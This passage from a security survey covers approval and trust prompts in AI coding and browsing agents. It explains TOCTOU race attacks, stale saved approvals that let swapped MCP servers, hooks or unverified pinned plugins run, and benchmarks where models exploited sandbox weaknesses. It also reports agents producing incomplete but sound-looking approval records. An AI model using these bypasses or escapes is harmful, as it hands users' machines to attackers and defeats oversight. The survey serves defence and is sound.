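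All these systems limit which steps may run early. In the design by Yu and colleagues, a guessed step works on a private copy of the project's files, and the system blocks anything the step tries to send over the network. The system records which version of each file the step read. When the main agent asks for the same step, the system releases the result only if those files haven't changed. The researchers audited 4,010 results and found none that the system had wrongly accepted. The system never runs a step early if the step restarts a service, submits finished work, or has effects that the system can't reverse or trace.

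*Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) allows a step to run early if it has no side effects, if running it twice has the same result as running it once, or if the system can compensate for it. Sending an email or charging a card must wait, however much time an early start would save. Other designs try to let more steps run early. *AOSpec* (2026) runs tools with side effects early inside sandboxes that can reverse changes to files and programs. PASTE, a system described in *B-PASTE* (2026), lets the operator set a rule for each tool. For example, a web search may run early, but a package installation may do so only as a rehearsal that installs nothing.

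A system could instead let any step run early if the model is confident enough in its guess. *SPECMEM* (2026) compared this approach with holding back tools that have side effects, such as moving money or deleting data, until the call is confirmed. In a simulation with 21 tools, 14 of which had side effects, relying on confidence reduced the harm from wrong guesses but didn't eliminate it. Holding back all 14 necessarily eliminated it, but delayed about 41 correct guesses in each run of 400 calls. About 214 safe calls per run could still start early.

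Most of these rules depend on whether a step changes anything, and treat a lookup as safe. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Tool Calls*, argue that this overlooks what the recipient of the request learns. In their example, a user asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. The agent looks up tenancy law, but also guesses what the user might need next and searches for available apartments and loan rates. The final answer doesn't use those searches, but the search providers now have reason to suspect that the user is short of money and about to move.

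To measure how much early calls reveal, researchers wrote 30 tasks, each with a sensitive fact behind it, and had an AI model infer the fact from what the outside services received. The model was right 44% of the time when the agent made only the calls it needed, and 97% when it also made early calls. Neither allowing only read-only tools nor deleting records afterwards changed that figure. It fell to 53% when the system made sensitive wording more general before sending a call, and to 42% when it used a local substitute for the outside service. The model chose from a fixed list of facts, which probably made its task easier than a real observer's. When a language model planned the agent's calls, the figure for unrestricted early calls was only 49%, and both protections brought it close to zero.

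By this reasoning, the early requests in Claude Code would have been unsafe even if they had changed nothing. A rule that permits early lookups must also require that the request reveal nothing the user hasn't already agreed to share with the recipient. The design by Yu and colleagues avoids the problem by blocking network traffic from early steps.

These methods also carry over only partly to a trust prompt. They are designed for cases where a slower model will check a guess and the worst expected outcome is that the guess was wrong, whereas a trust prompt exists because the project's author may be hostile. A private copy that limits the damage from an honest mistake may not stop code written to escape from it. Rashidi cites a benchmark in which capable AI models found and exploited known weaknesses that researchers had put in such containers. Until the user answers, an agent should therefore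 take only steps that run none of the project's code.

### Whether undo can replace approval

If an agent could reverse anything it did, asking the user first would matter much less. For example, an agent that changes one line in a project file and keeps the old version can restore the line if the user clicks "Undo". The technology for this works well. Rashidi describes one sandbox that can return to an earlier state within a few milliseconds, and another that reversed every action in its makers' own tests.

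Undoing a change to a file works only if no program has used the file in the meantime. In Cursor's 2025 flaw, the editor acted on the new server list as soon as it was on disk, so deleting the list afterwards would not have reversed anything the server had already done. Changes to files outside the project are harder to undo, because the user may not know which other programs read those files or when.

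Suppose the agent sends the user's API key to a stranger. Nothing the agent does on its own machine will get the key back. The user can cancel the key to prevent further use, but the stranger may already have used it to copy the team's files. Other secrets, such as a patient's diagnosis or the terms of a merger, can't be cancelled.

Mohammadi and colleagues have notation that makes the difference exact, with a small change of meaning. Let S be everything the agent did, including what the user later rejected, and let C be only what the user approved. Let Oᵢ(S) be what an outside observer i saw of S, and Oᵢ(C) what the same observer would have seen if the agent had done only C. Undo can replace approval only if two things are true:

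- after the undo, the user's machine is in the state that C alone would have produced;
- Oᵢ(S) = Oᵢ(C) for every outside observer i.

An edit in a private copy can meet both conditions, because the agent can discard the copy and nobody else has seen it. The leaked key fails the second, because the stranger has seen it and no later action can change that.

Undo also lets an action stand if the user overlooks the button, whereas an overlooked approval prompt blocks the action. Acceptance is a poor default for content from strangers, particularly late in a long session when the user has stopped reading closely.

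When a tool acts first, the user can judge the actual result instead of a description of it. A tool can preserve this advantage by making the change in a private copy, showing the user the differences, and altering the real file only after the user approves. Rashidi describes YoloFS, a file system that stages changes in a similar way. Its designers reviewed 290 reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks and found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and answering constant prompts. Staging lets users make one informed decision about a group of edits, provided the tool also shows the actual destination of each edit.

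Once hostile text has reached the model, the user can only partly undo its effects. Starting a new session without the text gives the model a clean context, but doesn't reverse any edits or requests the model has already made. If the agent saved notes for later sessions, the text may return with them.

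## Checks that go stale between the test and the use

A user can approve content before any of it runs and still be unprotected, because the content may change after the approval. This breaks the identity condition. Operating systems had the same problem decades before coding agents existed. There, a program did the checking, and attackers found ways to exploit the gap between the check and the next step even though it lasted only microseconds.

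### How a file name changes its meaning

The standard example of a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw comes from Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux and macOS. Some Unix programs run with the administrator's rights no matter who starts them, because some of their tasks require those rights. Such a program can write to any file on the computer, so before it writes to a file for a user, it has to check whether that user has permission to write to it.

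Several versions of xterm, a program that provides a terminal window, did this check when a user asked for a log of the session. An attack on such a program goes like this:

1. The user asks the program to save the log under a certain name, which at that moment belongs to an ordinary file of the user's own.
2. The program asks the operating system whether this user may write to the file with that name. The answer is yes.
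3. The user makes the name refer to a protected file instead, such as the system's list of passwords.
4. The program opens the name and writes to it. The operating system allows this because the program has the administrator's rights.

The answer in step 2 was correct, but it applied to a different file from the one the program opened in step 4. The program used a filename both times, and somebody else could change which file that name referred to.

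Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, set out two conditions for an attack. The program must leave a gap between two steps that depend on each other, and an untrusted person must be able to change what the name refers to during that gap. The second condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because a full file name is a route through a series of folders. Let w(x) be true if an untrusted person can change what x refers to during the gap. For a file f inside folders d₁ to dₙ,

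w(d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f) = w(d₁) ∨ w(d₂) ∨ … ∨ w(dₙ) ∨ w(f)

where ∨ means "or". One badly protected folder anywhere on the route is enough, even if the file itself and all the other folders are secure.

Bishop and Dilger also wrote a simple tool that searches a program's source code for suspicious pairs of steps. They ran it on sendmail, a mail program that attackers had often broken into. The tool reported 24 possible gaps, and after checking them by hand, they judged five to be real. One of the five could let an attacker read other people's mail or confidential files. Better tools would give fewer false alarms, but Bishop and Dilger showed that no tool can give the right answer for every program.

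### From the 1970s to MITRE's catalogue

Researchers usually trace the time-of-check-to-time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem to McPhee's *Operating System Integrity in OS/VS2* (1974), which describes the kinds of integrity problem in an IBM operating system and their general solutions. Four years later, Bisbey and Hollingworth's *Protection Analysis* reported on a project for the US Defense Department's research agency that tried to break the search for security flaws into methodical steps, so that people without much expertise could carry it out. Bishop and Dilger credit that project and another from the 1970s with describing TOCTOU flaws as a kind of timing error.

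*Protection Errors in Operating Systems* (Carlstedt, 1978), a companion report from the project, takes a broad view of the problem, covering operations that happen in the wrong order or at the wrong time relative to others. That description would fit both a check that goes stale and a trust prompt that appears too late. In one of Carlstedt's examples, a user's program asks the operating system for a service and tells it where in memory to find the details of the request. The system checks the details, then reads them again to carry out the request. The user can arrange for data from a file to overwrite the details between the check and the second read.

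Carlstedt noticed that such errors rarely occur by accident, because they require an unlikely coincidence of timing. When one does occur, people often blame the hardware. An attacker can create the coincidence deliberately, so a flaw that almost never causes trouble in ordinary use may still be useful to them.

The history of the file-name version is less certain. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, note that the Unix function for checking a user's access dates from 1979 and that its result has always been liable to go stale before a program opens the file. They looked for the first published description of the flaw and found none from before the 1990s, although several Unix veterans remembered it as common knowledge in the late 1980s. By 2004, the manuals for Apple's system and for FreeBSD, another Unix system, said the function "should never be used".

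MITRE's *CWE-367* is the modern catalogue entry for TOCTOU flaws. It covers any product that checks the state of something before using it, when that state can change in between and invalidate the check's result. MITRE classifies it as a type of race condition, a flaw in which the outcome depends on which of two activities happens first.

MITRE also warns that not every flaw involving links between files is a TOCTOU flaw. In the GhostApproval attack, for example, the link existed from the start, so nothing changed between the approval and the edit.

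TOCTOU flaws also occur without any files. GCVE's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition* listed 1,408 vulnerability records under CWE-367 in July 2026. One record from that month was about a login component that looked up a code and then deleted it. If two requests arrived together, both could find the code before either deleted it, and both could log in with it.

### Repeating the check

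Checking more carefully does not solve the problem if the program can check the user's permission only through the file's name. Dean and Hu proved this, assuming also that no single step both checks the permission and opens the file, and that the attacker can always act in time. The attacker puts the permitted file in place just before each check and the protected file back just after it. Every check then examines the permitted file and every other step uses the same protected one, so the program never finds an inconsistency, however many steps it adds.

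The third assumption is the weak one, because a real attacker sometimes acts too early or too late. Dean and Hu therefore proposed making the attacker win many races in a row. Suppose there are k races, the attacker wins each with probability p, and the races are independent, which means that winning one makes it no easier to win the next. The chance of winning all of them is

pᵏ

If p is 0.1 and k is 5, this is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

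Their actual scheme is stronger because each repetition adds two races. The program checks the name and opens the file, then repeats this pair of steps k more times, confirming each time that it has opened the same file as before. The attacker needs the permitted file in place at every check and the protected file at every opening, and so has to switch them between each step and the next. The k + 1 pairs of steps have 2k + 1 gaps between them, so the attacker's chance of success is about p²ᵏ⁺¹. With the same numbers as before, that is 0.1¹¹, or one in 100 billion. The attacker's chance shrinks exponentially as k increases, while the program's work grows only linearly.

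To find a realistic value for p, Dean and Hu attacked a program that checked only once. On a Linux computer with one processor, they succeeded once in 1.5 million attempts. A single processor usually finishes both steps before it switches to another program, so the attacker rarely gets a chance to act. On a computer with two processors, where the attacker's program can run at the same time as the victim's, they succeeded 117,573 times in a million, or about 12%. Nearly all computers now have several processors, so the second figure is more relevant.

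Dean and Hu suggested seven extra rounds, which would require an attacker to win 15 races. If the chance of winning each race, p, is 0.1, an attack succeeds on average once in 10¹⁵ attempts. A million attempts took one of their machines about 13 hours, so 10¹⁵ would take it about 1.5 million years.

They couldn't test this directly, because their attacks never succeeded against even one extra round. So they made the races easier to win by adding short pauses of random length to the program. On Linux, 99,992 attacks in 100,000 then succeeded with no extra rounds, 43,479 with one, and 550 with five. Each extra round multiplied the difficulty, as the formula predicts.

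Dean and Hu acknowledged that treating the races as independent was "obviously not realistic". They argued that some dependence wouldn't matter much, since the attacker's chance would still be the product of 2k + 1 smaller chances. They were more worried that an attacker might synchronize with the program and win every race, so they recommended random delays.

The following year Borisov, Johnson and colleagues published a reply, also titled *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, that broke the scheme. Their attack on the recommended seven rounds, with random delays, succeeded in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and all 100 on Solaris. With 100 rounds, their success rate ranged from 22% on Linux to 100% on FreeBSD.

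The calculation failed because the attacker could influence the timing of every round. Whatever helped the attacker win the first race helped just as much with every later one, so the wins had a common cause. An attacker who wins all 15 races in 98 of 100 attempts wins each race about 99.9% of the time, since 0.999¹⁵ is about 0.985. Dean and Hu's formula would have given nearly the same result for that value of p. They measured p with an attacker who could only guess at the timing, and wrongly assumed that a better attacker would face similar odds.

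Repetition protects well against accidents, such as a noisy sensor that occasionally gives a wrong reading, but much less against somebody who can affect all the readings at once.

### Removing the gap

Borisov and colleagues concluded that privileged programs should never use the separate check. MITRE's basic advice is also not to check before use, mainly because the check gives a false sense of security. It suggests shortening the gap between check and use when programmers have no better option, but adds that this "will not fix the problem". Three other remedies remove the gap, but each has drawbacks.

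The first fix is to open the file before checking it. When a Unix program opens a file, the system gives it a file descriptor, a handle that stays attached to that file even if somebody changes what the name refers to. If the program then does everything through the handle, including its checks, all the steps concern the same file. Sendmail's developers fixed the flaw that Bishop and Dilger reported this way, but the fix worked only on systems that had a version of the relevant function that accepted a handle.

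Opening a file before checking it can cause harm. In a reply on the Bugtraq security mailing list, der Mouse (1994) pointed out that opening a name can create a file where the user had no right to create one. The program can delete the file afterwards, but the damage may already be done, and the program may not know whether the file existed before. Dean and Hu mention that opening some devices rewinds a tape. In the terms used for agents, these effects come before the check, so a careless fix for identity can break precedence.

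A handle also lacks some of the information a check may need. On Unix, a user's access to a file depends on the permissions of every folder in its path as well as the file's own, but the handle provides only the file's. If an untrusted person can edit the file, the program may also check one text and use another, even though the handle still points to the same file.

Another remedy is to combine the check and the use into a single operation, so that nobody can act between them. In an example from University of Minnesota teaching slides, a program that needs a temporary file can ask the system to create one only if the name is free. Checking the name first and then creating the file would leave a gap between the two steps. For the permission check, Dean and Hu suggested adding an option to open a file with the user's rights instead of the program's.

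The cost here falls mostly on whoever writes the operating system. Programmers can combine only those checks that the system's designers thought of, and a program that has to run on many systems can't rely on an option that only some of them have. There is a slower substitute. The program starts a helper process that gives up the administrator's rights for good and then tries to open the file. The system checks the user's permission as part of opening it, and the helper passes the handle back. Borisov and colleagues measured the average time for each approach, in microseconds:

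| Method | Linux | FreeBSD | Solaris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check once, then open | 3 | 8 | 253 |
| Seven extra rounds | 30 | 91 | 2,210 |
| 100 extra rounds | 393 | 1,190 | 27,600 |
| Helper process | 135 | 582 | 5,750 |

The helper takes 45 times as long as the unsafe method on Linux. That could matter to a program that opens thousands of files a second, but nobody would notice the difference in one that opens a single file when a user asks. The helper is also faster than 100 extra rounds, which attackers could still beat.

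The remaining remedy is to work on a private copy that nobody else can change. According to course notes from the University of Washington, operating systems copy the details of a request before checking them, because the user's program could otherwise change them after the check. Carlstedt had recommended much the same for the overwritten request, by passing the values themselves instead of their location.

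The program must make the copy before the check and then use only the copy. Copying a few numbers is quick, but copying a large project takes time and disk space. The copy also goes out of date, so the program misses legitimate changes as well as malicious ones. The copy must also be complete, because if a copied script loads a second script by name from the original folder, an attacker can still change the second one.

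### When a person does the checking

Approval prompts have the same structure as the Unix flaw, except that a person does the check. Someone who reads a prompt for 30 seconds leaves a gap about ten million times as long as the three microseconds in the Linux measurement. If the tool saves the answer, the gap can last for months.

An attacker who has months doesn't need to win a race. Suppose a developer approves a project in March, and in June its author changes the program that the project starts. When the developer downloads the update, the tool finds the folder on its list of trusted projects and starts the new program. The author needed no access to the developer's computer. In the formula, p is close to 1, so it hardly matters how many times the tool checks its list. The author may have intended no harm in March, since a project can later change hands or a thief can take over its author's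 account.

Asking the person again would be a real check, unlike rechecking the list, but only if they looked at the new contents each time, which few people would keep doing.

The Unix remedies also work less well here. No operating system can make a person's decision part of one indivisible step, because it would have to stop everything else that might change the files while the person thought. A handle ensures that the tool uses the same file the person saw, but somebody can still edit that file while the prompt is on the screen. A private copy does work, because the tool shows the person a fixed copy and, if they agree, runs only that copy. This suits a single script or a list of settings, but in a project folder that changes many times a day, the user would have to keep working from an old copy or approve a new one after every change.

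## Agent approvals that outlast what was approved

Coding agents usually save a user's approval so that they don't have to ask again every session. The saved approval refers to something the agent can recognize next time, such as a folder or a server. If the content has changed by then but the reference still matches, the agent runs something the user never approved.

### What a saved approval refers to

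The table compares four kinds of reference. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the content itself.

| Reference | What the user approved | Changes that leave the reference the same |
|---|---|---|
| Folder path | The project in a certain folder | Any change to the files in the folder |
| Server name | The MCP server with a certain name | Any change to the program that the name starts |
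| Version label | A certain version of a plugin | Any new code that the publisher puts under the same label |
| Hash | Content with a certain fingerprint | None, as far as the hashed content goes |

The identity condition requires content(e) = content(a), meaning that what runs is exactly what the person approved. An agent with saved approvals tests something weaker. Let ref(c) be the reference it saves for content c. It reuses an approval whenever

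ref(content(e)) = ref(content(a))

This guarantees that the content is the same only if different content never shares a reference. Paths, names and labels can't guarantee that, because people choose them and can change the content they refer to. A hash such as SHA-256 can for practical purposes, because it is designed to make it infeasible to find two different files with the same hash.

Loose references are popular with good reason, because an approval saved under the folder's path survives every edit. If it were saved under a hash of the whole folder, the first edit would invalidate it.

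### Cursor's approval of a server by name

In the summer of 2025, Cursor asked users to approve an MCP server the first time it appeared in a project, then saved the approval under the server's name. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) showed that Cursor did not ask again if the program behind the name changed. An attacker who could edit a shared project could add a harmless server, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace it. Cursor would start the replacement every time the colleague opened the project.

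*Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (MITRE, 2025) lists Cursor versions up to 1.2.4 as affected and gives a severity score of 7.2 out of 10. The attacker needed permission to change the project or some way to write files on the victim's computer. Most strangers would have neither, but someone using a colleague's stolen account could have permission to change the project.

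Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix 13 days later in version 1.3. Cursor did not mention the fix in the release notes, so Charikov and colleagues tested the new version. Any change to a server's configuration, even an extra space, now triggers the approval prompt again.

Some of these prompts are unnecessary, because an extra space doesn't change what the server does. To avoid them, Cursor would need code that decides which differences are harmless, and a mistake in that code could let an attacker's change through. Asking about every difference is simpler, and server configurations probably change too rarely for the extra prompts to bother users much.

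### Trusted folders whose settings change

Six months later, the security company Mindgard reported a similar problem in three other agents. Its *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes how Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI kept trusting a folder after its configuration changed. If a project update changed which programs the agent should start, the agent started the new ones in the next session without asking. Gemini CLI's trust prompt listed a project's servers when the user first opened the folder, but did not reappear when the list changed.

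Mindgard reported the behaviour to all three companies in February 2026, and all three closed the reports without treating it as a vulnerability. Google said the behaviour was intended. Anthropic said that trusting a project includes trusting its later contents, and that users should rely on their normal development process, such as code review, to catch bad changes. OpenAI added that a prompt after every change could wear users out, particularly if several tools on the same computer each showed a prompt for the same change.

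The companies have a point that Mindgard doesn't fully answer. A developer who downloads an update usually goes on to build and test the project, which runs the changed code anyway, so an attacker who can change the settings can often change the program instead. But the developer may want to read the update before running it, and may start the agent to help. The agent then starts whatever the new settings specify before the developer has read the update.

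Code review is also a weak defence here. As Mindgard notes, a reviewer can easily miss one altered word in a settings file among forty changed files, especially if they don't know that the agent starts programs from that file. The people who can edit a project also change over time, so an approval that the user gave in January also covers changes made by a contractor who joins in July.

Some changes never pass through review. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) mentions three malicious npm packages that added hooks to Claude Code's settings in the projects where developers installed them. The hooks then ran whenever someone reopened one of those projects. An approval tied to the folder's path doesn't prevent this, because installing a package doesn't change the path.

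Mindgard proposes that agents hash the relevant settings and any files they refer to when the user approves the folder. If a hash differs at the start of a later session, the agent would show the user what changed and who changed it, and wait for the user to agree before using the new settings. VS Code already asks users to reconfirm that they trust an MCP server after its configuration changes. Mindgard argues that this would add little prompt fatigue, because these settings stay the same for months and most users would see no extra prompts in an ordinary week. That sounds right for a settled project, though the post gives no measurements.

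### Plugin4Shell and the unchecked version

Plugin marketplaces already use hashes to stop approved code from changing. After someone reviews a plugin at one commit (a saved snapshot of the code), the marketplace pins the plugin by directing agents to install only that commit. Git identifies each commit by a hash, so the pin should be much stronger than an ordinary version label.

In September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed that the pin did not work in four widely used agents. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit but never verified that they had received it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version.

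A hash protects nobody unless a program compares it with the content. Without that comparison, the agents were in effect using the pin as a label. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the remedy as a single added check, in which the agent looks at what it has actually installed and stops if it doesn't match the pin. The makers responded as follows:

| Agent | State on 21 September 2026 |
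|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix released |
| Gemini CLI | Google is retiring it and will not fix it |

The victim did not have to do anything, because an installed plugin could change during an update. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, notes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. AIR had told the companies in June, three months before it published. Anthropic must have released its fix by 25 June, because Manifold was testing a later version of Claude Code that day.

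An organisation could not protect itself by reviewing and pinning its own plugins, because the agent itself lacked the check. AIR adds that a marketplace could reduce the risk but not remove it. AIR sells its own marketplace, which it says the flaw did not affect.

Users of unpinned plugins have even less protection. Red Hat (2026) warns that reinstalling such a plugin fetches whatever its author has published at that moment, and the author may no longer be the person the user trusted. In earlier research, AIR reported that 925 skills (packages of instructions and scripts for agents) had been hijacked through takeovers of their repositories. About 134,000 agents used those skills.

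### How Codex ties approval to content

Codex now uses content-bound approval for hooks, meaning that an approval ends when the approved content changes. direnv did the same for its settings scripts long before coding agents existed. According to Datadog Security Labs, OpenAI added the protection in stages. Version 0.122.0 stopped Codex from loading hooks in folders the user doesn't trust. In version 0.129.0, Codex began to hash each hook's definition, the entry that specifies the command and when to run it. Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup.

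In a trusted folder, the process is roughly this:

1. Codex reads the hook's definition and computes its hash.
2. It checks whether the user has already approved a definition with that hash.
3. If so, the hook can run at its set moment.
4. If not, Codex skips the hook until the user has reviewed the definition.
5. When the user approves it, Codex keeps that decision for later sessions.

If someone edits the definition, its hash changes and step 2 fails, so Codex asks again. If the user ignores the review, the hook doesn't run and the user stays safe. Hooks that an organisation's administrators install are exempt, which is reasonable because they don't come from the project.

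The protection stops at the edge of the definition. Suppose a project has a hook that runs a setup script whenever a session starts, and a developer approves it on Monday. On Thursday somebody changes the script:

| | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Hook definition | Run the setup script | Run the setup script |
| Hash of the definition | 4f9a… | 4f9a… |
| What the script does | Installs the project's libraries | Installs the libraries and deletes the developer's backups |
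| Does Codex ask? | Yes | No |

Codex compares the hash of Friday's definition with the hash of Monday's and correctly finds that the definition is the same. But it doesn't compare the script's hashes, which must also match for what runs on Friday to be the same as on Monday. Any other programs the script starts or files it reads need the same test.

In August 2026, Datadog Security Labs found that Codex has no such review for a project's MCP servers. Once the user trusts the folder, Codex starts them without asking about each one. OpenAI has therefore addressed only part of Mindgard's complaint, because a server's configuration can still change without a new prompt.

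*When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) describes how the developers of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, dealt with a TOCTOU flaw in March 2026. OpenClaw now refuses to run a script unless the approval is tied to exactly one script file on the user's computer. This would catch the change to the setup script above, but not a change to a second file that the script loads.

### How many prompts full hashing would cause

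An agent could hash every file that an approved command reads and end the approval when any of those files changes. Hossen used the histories of 20 public projects to estimate how often that would happen. Each case started from one file that a person might approve, usually a workflow (a list of steps for building or releasing software). Hossen then worked out which other files in the project determined the outcome and counted the commits that changed any of them.

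Of 5,251 commits, 542 changed at least one relevant file, and 296 of those (54.6%) left the approved file unchanged. The table shows how four kinds of approval would have fared.

| What the approval covers | Commits that would end it | Relevant changes it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the command | 0 | 542 |
| The approved file | 246 | 296 |
| Every file the run reads | 542 | 0 |
| The whole project at one commit | 5,251 | 0 |

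Covering all the relevant files would therefore mean a new prompt after about one commit in ten, compared with one in 21 for the approved file alone. The 296 extra prompts are for the changes that a hash of the single file would miss. Those changes all came from ordinary development with no attacker involved, so they show how often a gap opens, not how often anyone exploits it.

The share of missed changes is uncertain. One project accounts for 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. Hossen also chose projects in which the approved file relies on others, so an approval for a self-contained script would miss a smaller share. The share of commits that trigger a prompt varies even more, from about 2% for files that set approval policies to 47% for small reusable build steps.

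One commit in ten sounds manageable, but developers often download many commits at once. If relevant changes occurred at random and a developer downloaded 20 commits each morning, the chance of at least one new prompt that day would be

1 − (1 − 542/5,251)²⁰ ≈ 0.89

With one approved command, the developer would see a prompt on nearly nine mornings in ten. Real changes tend to come in clusters, which would lower that figure, but a developer with several approved commands would see more prompts. Most people would soon stop reading them, and the approval would then protect them little more than one saved under the folder's path.

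Hooks and server configurations are a better place to start. There are few of them, they run without a request from the user, and they probably change much less often than build and release files. An agent can hash each definition together with the script it starts directly, and show all the changes in one prompt after an update. The prompt should show the changed lines, because a person can judge three of them in a minute but will rarely reread a whole script. The hash doesn't cover other files the script loads, so the agent still needs a sandbox to limit what those files can do.

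If the run can use a fixed snapshot, nobody needs to choose files. The user approves one commit and the agent runs exactly that commit, as many automated release systems can. Hossen recommends this where possible, but it doesn't suit an approval meant to last while the project changes.

### Listing the files that matter

The hard part of hashing is deciding which files to include. Hossen calls an approval sound if it covers every file the run may read, and exact if it also covers nothing else. An approval that isn't sound can let an attack through, while a sound approval that isn't exact only causes unnecessary prompts.

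Hossen first drew up lists for 30 candidate files, partly by hand and partly with a program that followed references between files. Only eight lists passed a closer check. Twelve needed changes, and Hossen dropped the other ten cases, mostly because their lists couldn't be completed.

Coding agents seem a natural choice for this job because they have already read the project. Hossen gave Codex and Claude Code four approval tasks and asked them to compute one hash over all the files each task depended on. In 62 usable runs, they computed the hash correctly 61 times and covered all the relevant files 59 times.

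The failures were serious, though. One task used Terraform, a tool that creates cloud services from text files describing them. Over 16 identical runs, the two agents chose five different sets of files. In two runs, Claude Code included none of the 42 Terraform files, so the approval would have stayed valid however much the deployment changed. The approval records from those two runs had correct hashes and looked just like the sound ones.

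Hossen ran the study in June 2026, with Codex's model set to do no extended reasoning, and newer models may well choose better. But a checker that relies on the agent's list still cannot verify that the list is complete. Asking the agents whether one file was enough did not help either. On the one task where a single file was enough, the agents answered no in 15 of 16 runs.

Hossen therefore suggests treating the agent's list only as a proposal and taking the real list from a source that a program can check. Some tools can report their own inputs. Terraform, for example, can save a plan that includes the configuration it came from, then carry out that plan. A project can also keep a list of the relevant files, as long as the approval covers the list too. Another option is for the approval to cover whole folders, which is simple and usually sound but leads to prompts about unrelated edits.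 It can also miss files. In two of the three tasks that needed several files, one relevant file was outside the obvious folders.

### Approvals for a single action

Content can also change between the approval and execution of a single action. Many agents pause before a risky action, save their progress, and resume when the user approves. The saved progress includes the action's details, such as the amount of a payment, so the agent needs to make sure it carries out the same action the user saw.

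*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested whether software for building agents ties an approval to the exact action the user approved. Of the eight systems where the researchers could measure this, three did, one did partly and four did not. OpenAI's Agents SDK, one of the three, rejects a resumed run if the details differ from those the user approved.

In five cases, the agent also used the same approval twice, repeating the action after someone restored an earlier saved state and resumed from there. If the action is a payment, this can cause harm even though the approved content hasn't changed. The usual remedy is to give each approval its own number and an expiry time, and to mark it as used before the action begins.

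An approved action can also become wrong even if its details stay the same. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a manager approves payment of an invoice, but the company then blocks the supplier, so nobody would approve the payment now. The paper proposes a system that ties each approval to the relevant circumstances as well as to the action, so blocking the supplier cancels the approval. Somebody still has to specify in advance which circumstances matter, which is another form of the problem of listing the right files. The researchers wrote those specifications by hand for their approval tests.

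### When the agent relies on its own earlier check

Often no person approves the individual step. The agent looks something up, decides what to do and acts, and the facts may change while it decides. There is still little research on this. Rashidi found only two papers on TOCTOU flaws among 39 on the security of how agents execute actions. Rashidi also argues that much of the separate work on MCP deals with the same problem of validating a state that can change.

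Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built TOCTOU-Bench to study the problem. It contains 66 tasks of at least two steps each, taken from an existing collection about banking, travel, office work and workplace chat. They counted a run as vulnerable if a later step assumed that information read in an earlier step was still true. An agent might find a free hour in a calendar and then book it, although a colleague could take the hour in between. By this definition, 56 of the 66 tasks could be vulnerable. A run counts even if nobody interferes, so the figures measure opportunities for an attack rather than successful attacks.

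The researchers tested three defences with OpenAI's GPT-4o model:

- **Prompt rewriting**: a model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- **State monitoring**: a monitor looks for pairs of steps that a model has marked as risky, then stops the agent and alerts the user. It caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the reference solutions, but only 14% in the agent's own plans.
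- **Tool fusing**: the system joins two risky steps into one operation, so that the model doesn't stop to think between them. In the chat tasks, the average gap fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three defences in place, the share of runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to five. The 12% is puzzling because 55 vulnerable plans out of 66 would be 83%. The monitor may have detected only 14% of those 55 plans, or about eight, which is 12% of 66. The 12% therefore seems to count only the vulnerabilities the monitor detected, and the true share was probably much higher both before and after.

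The shorter gap is the more convincing result. Combining the defences cut the gap by 95%, from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. But 0.08 seconds is still thousands of times longer than the gaps attackers have exploited in file systems. Fusing the steps also works only if the second needs no judgement, because the model can't use the first step's result to decide what to do next.

### Web pages that change before the click

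Agents that use a web browser have a longer gap, because the model may spend 10 seconds studying a page before it clicks. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. The test pages changed on a fixed schedule while the agent was planning, and all ten agents made mistakes.

| What changed | Example | Agents affected |
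|---|---|---|
| The layout | A pop-up covers the link the agent meant to click | 7 of 10 |
| A value | A ticket's price rises above the user's limit | 10 of 10 |
| Whether a step is still valid | A one-time login code expires | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that coped with layout changes identify a link or button by its place in the page's code, whereas most of the others click at a position on the screen. A screen position, like a file name, can end up referring to something else. A reference to the button itself is more like a file handle and stays with the same button, but it gives no protection if the price next to the button changes.

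Expired codes are less of a security problem than the other two because they mostly leave the agent stuck or retrying, while a changed price can cost the user money. The study shows such mistakes are easy to cause, but the tests with scheduled changes don't show how often they happen in normal browsing.

Jiang and colleagues then added a defence to one of the vulnerable agents. The defence records changes to the page while the model plans and checks the record just before the agent acts. If anything relevant has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. The agent failed in all 14 cases without the defence, but made none of those mistakes with it in ten attempts at each case. A written instruction to watch for page changes made no measurable difference, because it did not alter the order of the agent's steps.

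The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and cut the gap from about 10 seconds to 0.13. The researchers argue that an attacker would struggle to hit such a short gap because planning time varies unpredictably. That may be true of most websites, but Dean and Hu also relied on unpredictable timing to protect files, and Borisov and colleagues defeated their scheme within a year.

A score of zero mistakes also doesn't measure how useful the agent still is, because a defence that cancelled every action would score just as well. Many pages change constantly for harmless reasons, such as a new advertisement, and the researchers acknowledge that this can cause needless interruptions. A narrower check would cover only what the decision depends on, such as the price and the button, but somebody would have to decide what to include.

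Closing the gap completely would require browser support. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an agent could send the browser an action together with the conditions it depends on, such as a button's identity and the text beside it. The browser would act only if those conditions still held. Otherwise, the agent would have to look at the page again.

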